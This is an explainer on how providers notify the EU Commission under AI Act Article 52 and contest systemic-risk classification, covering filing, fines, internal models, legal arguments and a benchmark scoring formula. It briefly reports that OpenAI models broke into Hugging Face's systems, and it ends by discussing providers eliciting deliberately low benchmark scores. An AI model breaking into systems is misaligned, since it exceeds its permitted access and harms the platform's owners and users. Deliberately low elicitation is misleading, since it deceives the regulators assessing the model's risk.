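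A provider that accepts the classification can therefore keep its filing short. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to add the length of the training run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture, so that the authority could check the compute figure. The AI Office is likely to ask for these details, so a provider close to the threshold would do well to include them voluntarily, especially if it intends to argue about the model's capabilities.

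The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page has the current filing instructions and technical guidance to download. Providers must submit the notification through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents. Under the original instructions of July 2025, providers had to contact the AI Office at a dedicated email address. Those instructions still appear elsewhere, for example on a page of the same name from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre.

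A provider outside the EU may file the notification itself or through its authorised representative. It must appoint the representative before it places the model on the EU market, but the notification may be due months earlier, so the provider should not wait for the appointment before filing.

The European Commission's 2026 regulation also has rules on electronic documents, although it is again uncertain whether they cover notifications. Documents need a qualified electronic signature, the most secure kind under EU law, and count as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. If the Commission cannot open a file or verify the signature, the document does not count as received, though the sender gets a chance to correct the problem. It is therefore sensible to obtain the signature before the notification period starts and to file several days before the deadline.

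### Arguments about a model that does not exist yet

Under Article 52(2), a provider may present its arguments "with its notification". In the planned run above, the notification is due by 1 March, seven weeks before the model crosses the threshold, so the provider will not yet have a finished model to test.

Under the Commission's Guidelines, a provider may argue that its model "will not have" high-impact capabilities. It may base this argument on the information it has at the time, including predicted benchmark results.

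Even with forecasts, another difficulty remains, because the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. The model in the planned run might not be released until the summer. Its predicted results could look close to those of the leading models on the filing date, but those models may be well ahead of it by the time it is released.

Providers of models released before August 2025 are better placed to contest the classification, because their 2027 deadline appears to cover the notification too. They could test their finished models and compare them with the leading models of 2027.

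Article 52 does not settle whether a provider can add to its arguments later. Adding to them while the Commission is still considering them looks fairly safe. The Article sets no deadline for the decision, and if the Commission intends to reject the arguments, the provider can respond to a draft decision first. If the assessment takes two or three months, the provider may be able to include test results from the real model in that response.

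Sending a notification without arguments and first presenting them months later is much less safe. "With its notification" naturally means at the same time, so the Commission could refuse to consider the late arguments.

The provider could counter that Article 52(2) gives the right to present arguments to the provider of a model that "meets" the condition, and that the notification must show that the model has met it. A planned model has not yet met the condition. On this reading, a provider could notify when it foresees that the model will cross the threshold, and again when it does, attaching its arguments to the second notification. The Commission would probably reply that the Article requires only one notification and that the Guidelines already allow arguments about future models. A provider that tries this should also put its best arguments in the first filing and state there that test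 results will follow.

A provider whose arguments the Commission has rejected is in the weakest position. Only providers whose models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII have the right to request a reassessment after six months. If the Commission rejects a forecast and the finished model is then less capable than predicted, Article 52 neither provides for a second attempt nor obliges the Commission to reopen the case. The provider could still rely on general principles of EU law to ask the Commission to reconsider in light of new facts. If the Commission accepts the arguments and the model is more capable than predicted, the provider must notify again.

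Staged notification would largely solve this problem if providers could include arguments in the later submissions. Erben and colleagues proposed it to give the regulator better information for assessing risk, but a submission at the end of training would also be the obvious place for the provider to present its first real test results.

### What happens if a provider does not notify

If the Commission designates a model under Article 52(1) because its provider did not notify, the provider's duties are backdated. By the time the Commission decides, the provider may already have missed months of risk assessment and incident reporting.

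A provider that never notified the Commission may have lost its chance to contest the classification, because arguments under Article 52(2) are submitted with the notification. The right to reassessment does not cover a designation made after a failure to notify. General EU law should still give the provider a hearing before the Commission decides. A late notification is probably better than none, because Article 52(2) does not exclude arguments submitted with a late one.

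Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €50 million up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover.

The Commission's power to fine began only in August 2026, but it covers earlier failures that are ongoing. The Guidelines told providers that were training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 for later release in the EU to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date. A provider that still has not notified it can be fined now.

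Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the Commission's 2026 regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep the model off the market before it opens proceedings.

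The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but for continuing conduct the period starts only when the conduct ends. Failing to notify is probably continuing conduct, so a provider cannot expect to be safe from a fine after five years without notifying. Each formal request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years.

The AI Office has several ways to learn of a model that a provider has not notified. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose AI models. He also concludes from the Office's first requests for information that it expects providers to have already checked the systemic-risk criteria.

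### Models kept for internal use

It is disputed whether a company must notify the Commission of a model that it trains well above the threshold but never releases. The question became a practical one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's own report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the break-in was a research model that the company used only internally.

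The dispute does not affect a model that the provider intends to release in the EU. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market (Article 2(8)). But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, explains that the duty to notify applies during the development of models intended for release in the EU.

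*Recital 97* excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the next sentence of the recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to" the relevant obligations. In March 2025, the European Commission read the two sentences together and treated the exclusion as not covering systemic-risk models. Its July 2025 Guidelines repeat the tests about essential processes and people's rights but do not mention this limit.

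According to the law firm Weil, the Act generally does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, provided the model passes those two tests. The binding articles give this reading good support. They define a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and a company that keeps a model to itself has not obviously supplied it to anyone. Recital 97 cannot bring such a company under the Act, because recitals impose no duties of their own.

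The opposite view also has support. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies four ways to bring internal models within the Act's scope under Article 2(1). Another argument rests on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if a company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes using it oneself in the EU. A company whose engineers in Paris rely on an internal coding agent might therefore have placed the underlying model on the market. The argument is much weaker if the company uses the agent only in California.

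A company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo emphasizes that this exception is complicated. The difficult case is a model that helps build the company's next models, a use that Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes as one of the most consequential uses of internal AI. The company can call this research, but it is also commercial product development, and the exemption requires scientific research to be the sole purpose.

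The test of what is "essential" to a service could matter just as much. In the distillation example from the previous section, the parent is an internal model if the company sells only the student. The Commission could argue that the company must notify it of the parent, because the student could not exist in that form without the parent, which makes the parent essential to the product. The company would reply that a process is essential only if the service needs it to keep running, and the student runs without the parent. The Guidelines do not resolve this disagreement.

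Under the current texts, the Commission is likely to require a notification from a company that uses a model above the threshold in the EU or relies on it to provide a service there. The binding articles favour the company if it runs the model only for research, entirely outside the EU, and the model plays no part in any product sold in the EU. In cases between these two, the company can consult the AI Office, or notify while stating that it does not accept that the Act applies.

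## The arguments a provider may make

A provider can contest the classification in two ways. It can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it (the capability argument), or it can concede those capabilities and argue that the model still presents no systemic risk (the no-risk argument). The Commission is open to the capability argument but has left little room for the no-risk argument, although the wording of the Act arguably fits the latter better.

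### The wording of Article 52(2)

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, the provider has to show that its model, although it meets the requirement for systemic-risk classification, "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics".

"Exceptionally" could mean only that such cases are rare. The Guidelines support this reading by describing models above the threshold as "typically" presenting systemic risks. The word could also require a provider to show that its model is unusual among models above the threshold. According to *EU AI Act*, a client note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, many models have passed or may pass the threshold without being nearly as large as the well-known ones. If most models above 10^25 FLOP are less advanced than the leading ones, a less advanced model is not unusual, and the second reading would keep it in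 a class meant for the most advanced models because many others are equally weak. The first reading is therefore better. But EU courts tend to interpret exceptions narrowly, so a provider should still explain how its model differs from a typical one with the same compute.

"Specific characteristics" means that the provider's argument must rest on the model itself. Architecture, training data, and the kinds of input and output clearly qualify, but the provider's size, its good record and the cost of compliance do not. The number of users is doubtful, because it can change while the model stays the same. A low level of capability is also slightly awkward, because whether it counts as low depends on what other models can do. A provider can deal with this by attributing the low capability to a feature of the model, such as narrow training data.

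The requirement that the model "does not present systemic risks" is the hardest part to satisfy, because a single remaining systemic risk keeps the model in the class. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) calls systemic risk under the Act an open-ended and shifting category, and cites a taxonomy with thirteen potential causes and fifty supporting factors. A provider that tries to rule out each risk directly therefore has no complete list to work from. The law firm DLA Piper also notes that it can be difficult to show that emergent properties have not appeared in a model and never will. The capability argument avoids most of this difficulty because it requires only a comparison with other models.

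### What changed after the April 2025 draft

The Act gives providers the right to contest, but the Commission did not explain which arguments it would consider until July 2025. Three months earlier, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* had listed seven topics for the Guidelines. Contesting systemic-risk status was not among them, so companies that answered the consultation had no draft rules on it to comment on. The consultation closed on 22 May, the Commission showed member states a version of the Guidelines on 30 June, and the final text followed on 18 July.

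Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls the contest procedure a key contribution of the Guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) also lists it among the changes between the two texts. Some of the other changes affect which argument a provider chooses.

| Point | April 2025 draft | July 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting systemic-risk status | Not covered | Two arguments, with mitigations excluded |
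| General-purpose status | Rebuttable presumption above 10^22 FLOP | Indicative criterion above 10^23 FLOP |
| A model trained only on code | An example of a model that might not be general-purpose | Example removed |
| Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) | Too immature to decide general-purpose status | Requested as evidence that a model lacks high-impact capabilities |

The provider of a large coding model could have used the AI Office's example in the April draft to argue that its model was too narrow to be general-purpose and therefore fell outside Chapter V. It can still make this argument, but it can no longer rely on that example, so Article 52(2) has become more important to it.

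### The capability argument

The European Commission's reasoning in the Guidelines runs as follows:

1. A provider succeeds under Article 52(2) if it shows that its model presents no systemic risks.
2. Systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities (Article 3(65)).
3. A model without those capabilities therefore cannot present systemic risk.
4. Above 10^25 FLOP the Act only presumes the capabilities, and the presumption may be wrong for a particular model.
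5. A provider that shows that its model lacks them has therefore shown everything that Article 52(2) requires.

The steps follow from one another, but they fit poorly with the opening words of Article 52(2), which is open to the provider of a model that "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)". A model meets that condition by having high-impact capabilities, not by exceeding the compute threshold. On a literal reading, a provider that uses Article 52(2) concedes that its model has those capabilities, and the words "although it meets that requirement" confirm this. The capability argument would then contradict the provision it relies on, leaving only the no-risk argument.

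The Commission's reading is still defensible. Under Article 51(2), the presumption applies "pursuant to paragraph 1, point (a)", so a model above the threshold counts as meeting the condition until its provider shows otherwise. Recital 112, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, links notification to "the requirements that lead to the presumption" and allows the provider to make its case in that notification. "That requirement" can therefore mean the compute threshold. Chapter V also contains no other procedure for rebutting the presumption, so without Article 52(2) a provider would probably have to wait for enforcement action to argue about capabilities.

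A contesting provider has no reason to argue for the literal reading, and the Commission is unlikely to argue against its own Guidelines. The literal reading would matter mainly if someone else, such as a competitor, managed to challenge an acceptance in court.

Another objection to Step 2 is that weaker models can also be dangerous. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, warns that a model can score below the frontier on general tests and still help with cyberattacks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model below the compute threshold, because the model could help at certain stages of creating a biological threat. The paper treats that specialised help as a high-impact capability in itself, whereas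 the test in the Guidelines is whether a model is among the most advanced.

The Commission also seems to have reservations about step 3, since the Guidelines allow it to accept that a model lacks high-impact capabilities and later designate the same model under Annex XIII. A provider that succeeds with the capability argument has shown that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, so it would be unwise to advertise the decision as proof that the model is safe.

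Several law firms, including Freshfields and Bird & Bird, mention only the argument that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. Quinn Emanuel lists both arguments, which is the more accurate reading of the Guidelines.

### Why the same model may be caught one year and not the next

The Commission compares a model with the leaders at the time of notification, and it expects their level to rise.

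Suppose a model scores 70 on a general test of ability. If its provider notifies the Commission in March 2027, when the leading models score between 68 and 80, the model is among them and keeps its systemic-risk classification. If another provider notifies the Commission of an identical model in March 2028, when the leading models score between 85 and 95, that provider has a strong case for exclusion.

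The two models could do the same harm. Treating them differently makes sense if the law is meant to address the risk a model adds to those that already exist, since a weaker model adds little once stronger ones are available. It makes less sense for a danger that depends on a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through a cyberattack in 2027 can still do so in 2028, even if stronger models have been released by then.

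*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how a regulator could make this comparison routinely. The regulator would choose a reference model at the edge of the leading group and classify models that score at least as well. Every six months it would update the tests and the required score, and some models would lose the classification each time. The paper's example of a reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024 and is now far behind the leaders. A regulator that still used it today would classify many models that nobody considers advanced.

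The Guidelines do not adopt such a routine or specify how large the leading group is. Most providers that contest should win if the group is the best three models, but few will if it includes every model within a year of the best. DLA Piper concludes that the Commission keeps broad leeway here. The definition refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, which suggests models with documented results. A provider therefore probably cannot show that its model is behind by citing reports of stronger, unreleased models.

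The rising standard does little for providers that have already notified the Commission. A model that entered the class in 2026 may be well behind by 2028, but the Guidelines contain no procedure for removing it on that ground. Article 51(1)(a) puts a model in the class if it "has" high-impact capabilities, and the provider could argue from the present tense that an overtaken model no longer has them. The compute presumption would still apply, however. The provider of an older model could therefore have the full set of duties while the provider of an equally capable newer model has none. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose six-monthly updates, which would raise the required scores for both models together.

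### The no-risk argument

This argument has a stronger legal basis than its neglect by law firms suggests. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues from the Act's purpose and structure that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient, because the model must also meet the rest of the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 52(2) supports this view, since its phrase "although it meets that requirement" would have almost no purpose if those capabilities were always enough for classification.

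Article 51(1), however, appears to make high-impact capabilities sufficient by themselves for classification. Recital 111 is more explicit: a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities" (quoted in Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre). The texts are easiest to reconcile if these capabilities put a model in the class and Article 52(2) lets the provider take it out by showing that the rest of the definition does not apply.

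The Guidelines acknowledge this possibility but give it one paragraph, which covers only arguments that will fail. A provider cannot rely on mitigations, whether implemented or planned. The European Commission reasons that a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The law firm Paul, Weiss concludes that safeguards belong in the provider's compliance work under Article 55.

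There are good reasons for the refusal. If filters took a model out of the class, the provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to test them, improve them or report when they failed. Nearly every leading developer has safeguards, so the exception could leave few or no models in the class. Safeguards also fail, and Vanschoren reports that many models have a failure rate above 10% on AILuminate, a benchmark that uses prompts designed to elicit dangerous or illegal behaviour. A provider that files before training can describe only planned, untested safeguards.

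The refusal to count safeguards has weaknesses too. Article 52(2) does not distinguish between characteristics that make a model safe by accident and those the provider built in for safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its parameters, so the refusals are as much a characteristic of the model as its grammar. A partial answer to the circularity objection is that the provider of an accepted model would have to notify again if it removed the safeguards, since that would surely be a substantial change. Carey's criticism of the Act's binary classification also applies, since a provider that has nearly eliminated the risks gets no credit for it when the Commission classifies the model.

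On balance, the refusal to consider mitigations is convincing for filters and refusal training, because users can get around them and a thief or a later modifier can remove them. It is less convincing for dangerous knowledge that the model never acquired. A provider that deletes all virology papers from the training data has arguably implemented a mitigation, but it has also changed what the model can do. The Guidelines call for information from providers on data curation because it affects capabilities. The provider should therefore present the deletion as a fact about the model's abilities, with test results, and avoid calling it a safeguard.

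The remaining no-risk argument is narrow, because the model must match the leading models overall yet be harmless for reasons other than safeguards. Such a language model is hard to imagine, since the skills that make it good at programming also help it find security flaws. A model that produces only images, sound or video is easier to imagine meeting both conditions. Even then, the evidence would be thin, because tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control are still at an early stage, according to Vanschoren. But if the Commission rejected every such argument on principle, the wording of Article 52(2) would lose much of its effect.

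### Five invented cases

**A large model trained inefficiently.** A company trains a model with 800 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens, many of them repeated or of poor quality. This takes about 4×10^25 FLOP, but the model performs no better than good models trained with a quarter of that compute. The capability argument fits this case well. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that capability can depend greatly on the quality of the training data, which a FLOP count does not capture. But the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one used four times the threshold amount. The notification is also due before training, so the company would have to predict that its expensive run will disappoint, and few companies would start such a run. The argument is more realistic for a finished model from before August 2025, or for an experimental design that has already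 done badly in small test runs.

**A model for less-used languages.** A public consortium might spend 1.4×10^25 FLOP on a model for Estonian, Irish, Maltese and similar languages that trails the leading models in mathematics, programming and reasoning but writes better Maltese than any of them. The definition of high-impact capabilities does not specify whether a model must match the leading models overall or in a single respect. If one respect were enough, this model would qualify for its Maltese, and almost any specialised model could qualify for something. An overall comparison makes more sense, and the consortium should win on it. The consortium would be wise to address harmful manipulation in its notification, because its model might write more persuasive propaganda in these languages than the leading models can. Wide adoption could also bring the model back into the class. High impact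 on the market is one of the Annex XIII criteria for designation, and the Commission presumes it once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

A studio that trains a text-to-video model with 2×10^25 FLOP has probably made a general-purpose model. It can argue that the most advanced models reason and write code, while its own only makes videos. In support, it can cite the Guidelines, where the European Commission accepts that no other modality confers as wide a range of capabilities as language. The tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest are weaker support. The studio's model could not score on them because they cover only text and code, but the same researchers warn that tests must represent the capabilities of interest. The studio should win if its model is mediocre even at video. If it is the best video model in the world, the Commission could reply that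 it sets the record for a capability that matters, because realistic fake footage could affect an election. The studio should then add the no-risk argument, which is stronger here than for a language model because a video generator cannot write malware, though the studio would still have to address manipulation.

A developer might have a language model as capable as the leading models and a separate program that blocks almost every dangerous request. It could not argue that the model falls short on capability, and its argument that the model poses no systemic risk would rest on the filters, which the Commission's Guidelines exclude from consideration. The developer could challenge that exclusion in court, since the Guidelines are not binding, but it would have to comply with the systemic-risk duties in the meantime. The filters would be more useful for meeting those duties than for contesting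 the classification.

**A capable model with few users.** A company offers a capable model to only 40 business customers. Under recital 110, systemic risk increases with a model's reach, but the definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact due to reach *or* due to actual or foreseeable harm, and having few users addresses only the first alternative. According to Röttger and colleagues, wide use mainly turns small biases into a problem for society, whereas the dangers of advanced capabilities are more closely tied to deliberate misuse, for which one malicious user may be enough. They also warn that counting an API's customers can badly understate a model's reach, because a single customer may run a service with millions of users. Notification also usually comes before release, when no model has users, so accepting an argument from low use at that stage would excuse every provider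 that makes it.

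## The evidence that a model lacks high-impact capabilities

The provider has to show, mostly with test scores, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission has not specified which tests count, which models to compare against or how large the gap must be, so the provider has to decide. Choosing a different reference model or different test settings can reverse the result.

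### What to submit

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a provider should include the information it has at the time of notification about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities. This covers actual or forecast benchmark results. The Guidelines' example of a forecasting method is scaling analysis, which extrapolates from smaller training runs. The first two rows of the table cover this information. The Commission strongly advises providers to add the evidence in the other rows, along with anything else that bears on capability.

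| Information | What it can show | How it can count against the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved benchmark results | How far the model trails the leaders on the same test | The Commission may get a higher score with better settings |
| Forecast benchmark results | Where the model will probably end up | The error may be larger than the gap |
| Architecture | An untried design that performs poorly for its compute | A standard design suggests standard performance |
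| Number of parameters and training examples | Inefficient use of compute, such as a huge model with little data | Large numbers of both suggest a strong model |
| Data curation and processing | Missing knowledge, such as very little code or science | Good curation gives more capability for the same compute |
| Training techniques | No reinforcement learning for reasoning | The provider can add it later |
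| Input and output modalities | A model that makes only images or video | Language output suggests a wide range of abilities |
| Expected tool use | No training for work with tools | Customers can connect tools themselves |
| Expected context length (how much text the model can handle at once) | Difficulty with long documents and projects | It has little bearing on short, hard problems |

Only the benchmark results measure capability. The other items help explain why a model trained with so much compute would score so low. The Commission will want that explanation because a low score can also come from a badly run test. The inefficiently trained model in the previous section had about ten training tokens per parameter, while the borderline model had 150. The lower ratio would prove little on its own, but together with poor benchmark scores it makes a good case that much of the compute was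 wasted.

The Commission also considers several of these facts when it decides whether to designate a model under Annex XIII, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute and the modalities. If a provider tells customers that its data is excellent but contests classification by saying the data is poor, the AI Office will probably compare the two descriptions.

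### An expert method for measuring capability

Hobbhahn and colleagues have published the most detailed public proposal for measuring "high-impact capabilities" as a number. The Commission has not adopted this expert proposal. The Joint Research Centre released it in October 2025 with five other external studies, saying only that it expected the findings to inform policy. A provider can use the method but cannot claim that a low score entitles it to an exclusion.

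The experts start by choosing benchmarks. A suitable one should be widely accepted, measure general ability, leave room above the best models' scores and be publicly available. It should also be cheap, meaning roughly that it costs no more than $1,000 to run and takes one skilled person no more than three days. They suggest six:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on 14 academic subjects, with ten options each
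- GPQA-diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions
- MATH level 5, the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, which tests models as coding agents
- a reduced version of MLE-bench, which tests them on machine-learning engineering.

For their worked example, the experts ran only the first four tests, on 33 models. They put the scores on a common scale so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate, then combined them using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models, called the first principal component. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so the four scores largely repeat the same information. The experts interpreted the first principal component as general capability.

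In their data, the first component accounted for 69% of the variation between models, and the next two for 18% and 6%. The final score therefore omits nearly a third of the variation, including differences such as one model being better at science and another at code.

The cut-off is the score of the regulator's reference model, which in the experts' example is GPT-4o. To save weak models from taking every test, the experts add a screen:

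1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro does not count as having high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5. Those below 40% on the first or 45% on the second drop out.
3. The remaining models take the other tests, and the regulator compares their combined score with the cut-off.

The experts call these percentages illustrative. Of their own 33 models, the first step removes 19 and the second removes three more. Eleven reach the third step, where two fall below the cut-off and nine, including the reference model, meet it.

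### Working the formula

With four tests the combined score is:

Score = 2.60 · M + 3.27 · G + 2.30 · L + 1.98 · H − 5.25

M is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval, all entered as fractions (66% is 0.66). A model with perfect results would score 4.90, and one that got everything wrong would score −5.25. The experts' annex lists GPT-4o at 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests. With the rounded weights, these results give 0.98, against 0.99 in the annex, which confirms the scale. The experts use GPT-4o's 0.99 as the cut-off in their example.

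Two invented models show how it works.

| Test | Weight | Model A | Contribution | Model B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.66 | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.42 | 1.37 | 0.50 | 1.64 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.80 | 1.58 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| Sum | | | 5.82 | | 6.90 |
| Score (sum − 5.25) | | | 0.57 | | 1.65 |

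Both models pass the first two steps of the screen. Model A then falls below 0.99 and would lack high-impact capabilities, while Model B would have them. The experts also offer a simpler version that averages the tests with roughly equal weights. It classifies both models the same way, with scores of 59.5% for Model A, 63.8% for GPT-4o and 70.5% for Model B.

In the annex, Llama 3.1 405B scores only 0.52, although Meta trained it with nearly four times the threshold compute. It would not reach the third step, because its 35.9% on GPQA-diamond is too low. The compute presumption would therefore have been wrong about Llama 3.1 405B under this method and with this reference model.

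But the data are rough. The experts call the example a proof of concept with known failures, and they filled a few gaps in the table with statistical estimates. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73.3% on MATH level 5 in that table, slightly more than OpenAI's much stronger o1-preview. One of those scores is surely wrong, and the weights in the formula come from the same table.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the stability of the model ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.97 after they added random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to every result, and between 0.91 and 0.93 after they dropped any one of the four tests. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but that is not enough for a provider near the cut-off, because errors of 2.5 points on each test shift the combined score by about 0.13, and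 Mistral Large, at 0.94, is only 0.05 below GPT-4o.

### With a 2026 reference model

The experts chose GPT-4o as the cut-off arbitrarily, using data from February 2025, and noted that by July of that year OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. The closest model to these in their table is o1-preview, at 2.79. If that is the cut-off, Model B, at 1.65, is well below the leading group, and only one of the other 32 models in the table, o3-mini, is still above the cut-off.

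The test company Vals AI has more recent scores for two of the four tests. As of 1 September 2026, its *MMLU Pro* page lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 92.4%, and its *GPQA Diamond* page lists the model at 93.4%. For the other two tests, the calculation can use o3-mini's results from the annex (95.2% and 97.0%), because they are so high that perfect scores would add only 0.17 to the result. This gives about 4.3 for Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator would probably choose a somewhat weaker reference model. GPT-5, from August 2025, comes to about 3.9 with the same o3-mini results.

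| Reference model | Cut-off | Model A (0.57) | Model B (1.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | Below | Above |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | Below | Below |
| GPT-5 | about 3.9 | Below | Below |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 4.3 | Below | Below |

The formula now separates strong models poorly, so this result is less useful to providers contesting a classification than it looks. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model by current standards, scores about 4.0 with the same stand-ins, slightly above GPT-5 and less than 0.4 below Claude Fable 5.1. In the annex, GPT-4o and o3-mini were 2.1 apart. The leading models are near the maximum scores on these tests, and smaller models are approaching them. A provider whose model scores 3.8 could not tell from this figure whether the model is close to the most advanced ones or far behind.

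The first-step screen has become outdated even faster. Only eight of the 138 entries on the Vals AI list for MMLU-Pro score below 65%, so it would remove almost none of them.

The experts' rule would not necessarily exclude these tests. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling, although the regulator may lower the ceiling if some of the answer keys are wrong. LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, lists a best GPQA-diamond result of 96.4% for October 2026, more than three points below 100%. Yet Vals AI has stopped running both tests on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026), another company that compares models, dropped GPQA-diamond from its index in September because models had saturated it. A provider that relied on these two benchmarks now would make its model look closer to the leading models than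 it is.

Broader indexes avoid some of this. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 59 benchmarks, including newer and harder tests, and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, which is a clear gap, while the four-test formula gives a difference of only about 0.4.

Even so, a single overall score hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166. It scores a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If the leaders differ by field, a provider contesting the classification should show that its model is behind in every field that matters, not only on average.

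### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

Most providers must notify before they have a finished model to test, so their scores will be forecasts. A scaling analysis usually has four steps:

1. The provider trains a series of small models with the same design and data mix, each with more compute than the last.
2. It measures each model's loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.
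3. It fits a curve to the results and extends it to the planned compute. Loss tends to follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by a similar proportion.
4. It converts the predicted loss into benchmark scores, using the relationship between the two in models that already exist.

The fourth step is the unreliable one. A multiple-choice score depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to particular wrong ones, and the average loss over a large body of text does not measure this. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that predicting capability from scaling laws is "still elusive" and should be only part of a wider assessment.

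Their own method builds on a variant called observational scaling laws. Researchers take published benchmark results for many existing models, instead of training small ones, and relate the principal components of those results to compute. In the research that introduced the approach, the first three components accounted for 97% of the variation, and the general capability measure rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. This is much cheaper for a provider, but it shows what a typical developer gets from a given amount of compute, while a contesting provider claims that its model is not typical.

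Providers have no standard figure for the error in such a forecast. A provider can estimate the error by fitting the forecast to its smaller trial models, predicting the largest trial model's scores, and reporting the difference between the predicted and actual scores. The error on the final model will probably be larger, because the extrapolation is longer.

A provider can also calculate how large a forecasting error would change its conclusion. Model A is 0.42 below the GPT-4o cut-off, and the four weights add up to 10.15, so if the forecast is about four percentage points too low on every test, the real model would be above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 3.9, the same forecast could be more than 30 points too low on every test without changing the conclusion. A provider with a weak forecasting method can therefore still succeed if its model is far enough below the cut-off.

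Training after the large pre-training run is the most likely source of a large error in the forecast. DeepSeek built V3 and its reasoning model R1 on the same base model, but Vals AI reports MMLU-Pro scores of 73.8% for V3 and 83.2% for R1. Vals AI also reports that Grok 4 Fast scores 62.1% on GPQA-diamond without reasoning and 85.4% with it. A forecast based only on small pre-trained models would miss gains of this size, so the provider should either include its planned reinforcement learning in the trial runs or state that it will not use any.

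Measurements of finished models are also inexact. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, with an uncertainty range of 159.0 to 164.9. The leading score rose by about 12.5 points in the ten months to June 2026, so the margin of about three points on either side equals more than two months of progress at the frontier. A forecast that a model will be three months behind the leaders is therefore nearly worthless, but a forecast of two years may be quite reliable.

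The Commission may soon have more forecasts to compare. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, a taskforce of companies that signed the Code of Practice has discussed requiring providers to estimate, with structured methods, when their future models will exceed the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. The Commission is also considering combining forecasts across the industry. If it does, a provider that tells the taskforce to expect a powerful model and then files a notification predicting a weak one will need to explain the discrepancy.

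### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's capabilities through the prompt, the time it has to reason and the software that runs it. Companies normally try hard to get high scores, but a provider contesting its model's classification has an incentive to get low ones, so poor elicitation by that provider is more suspicious.

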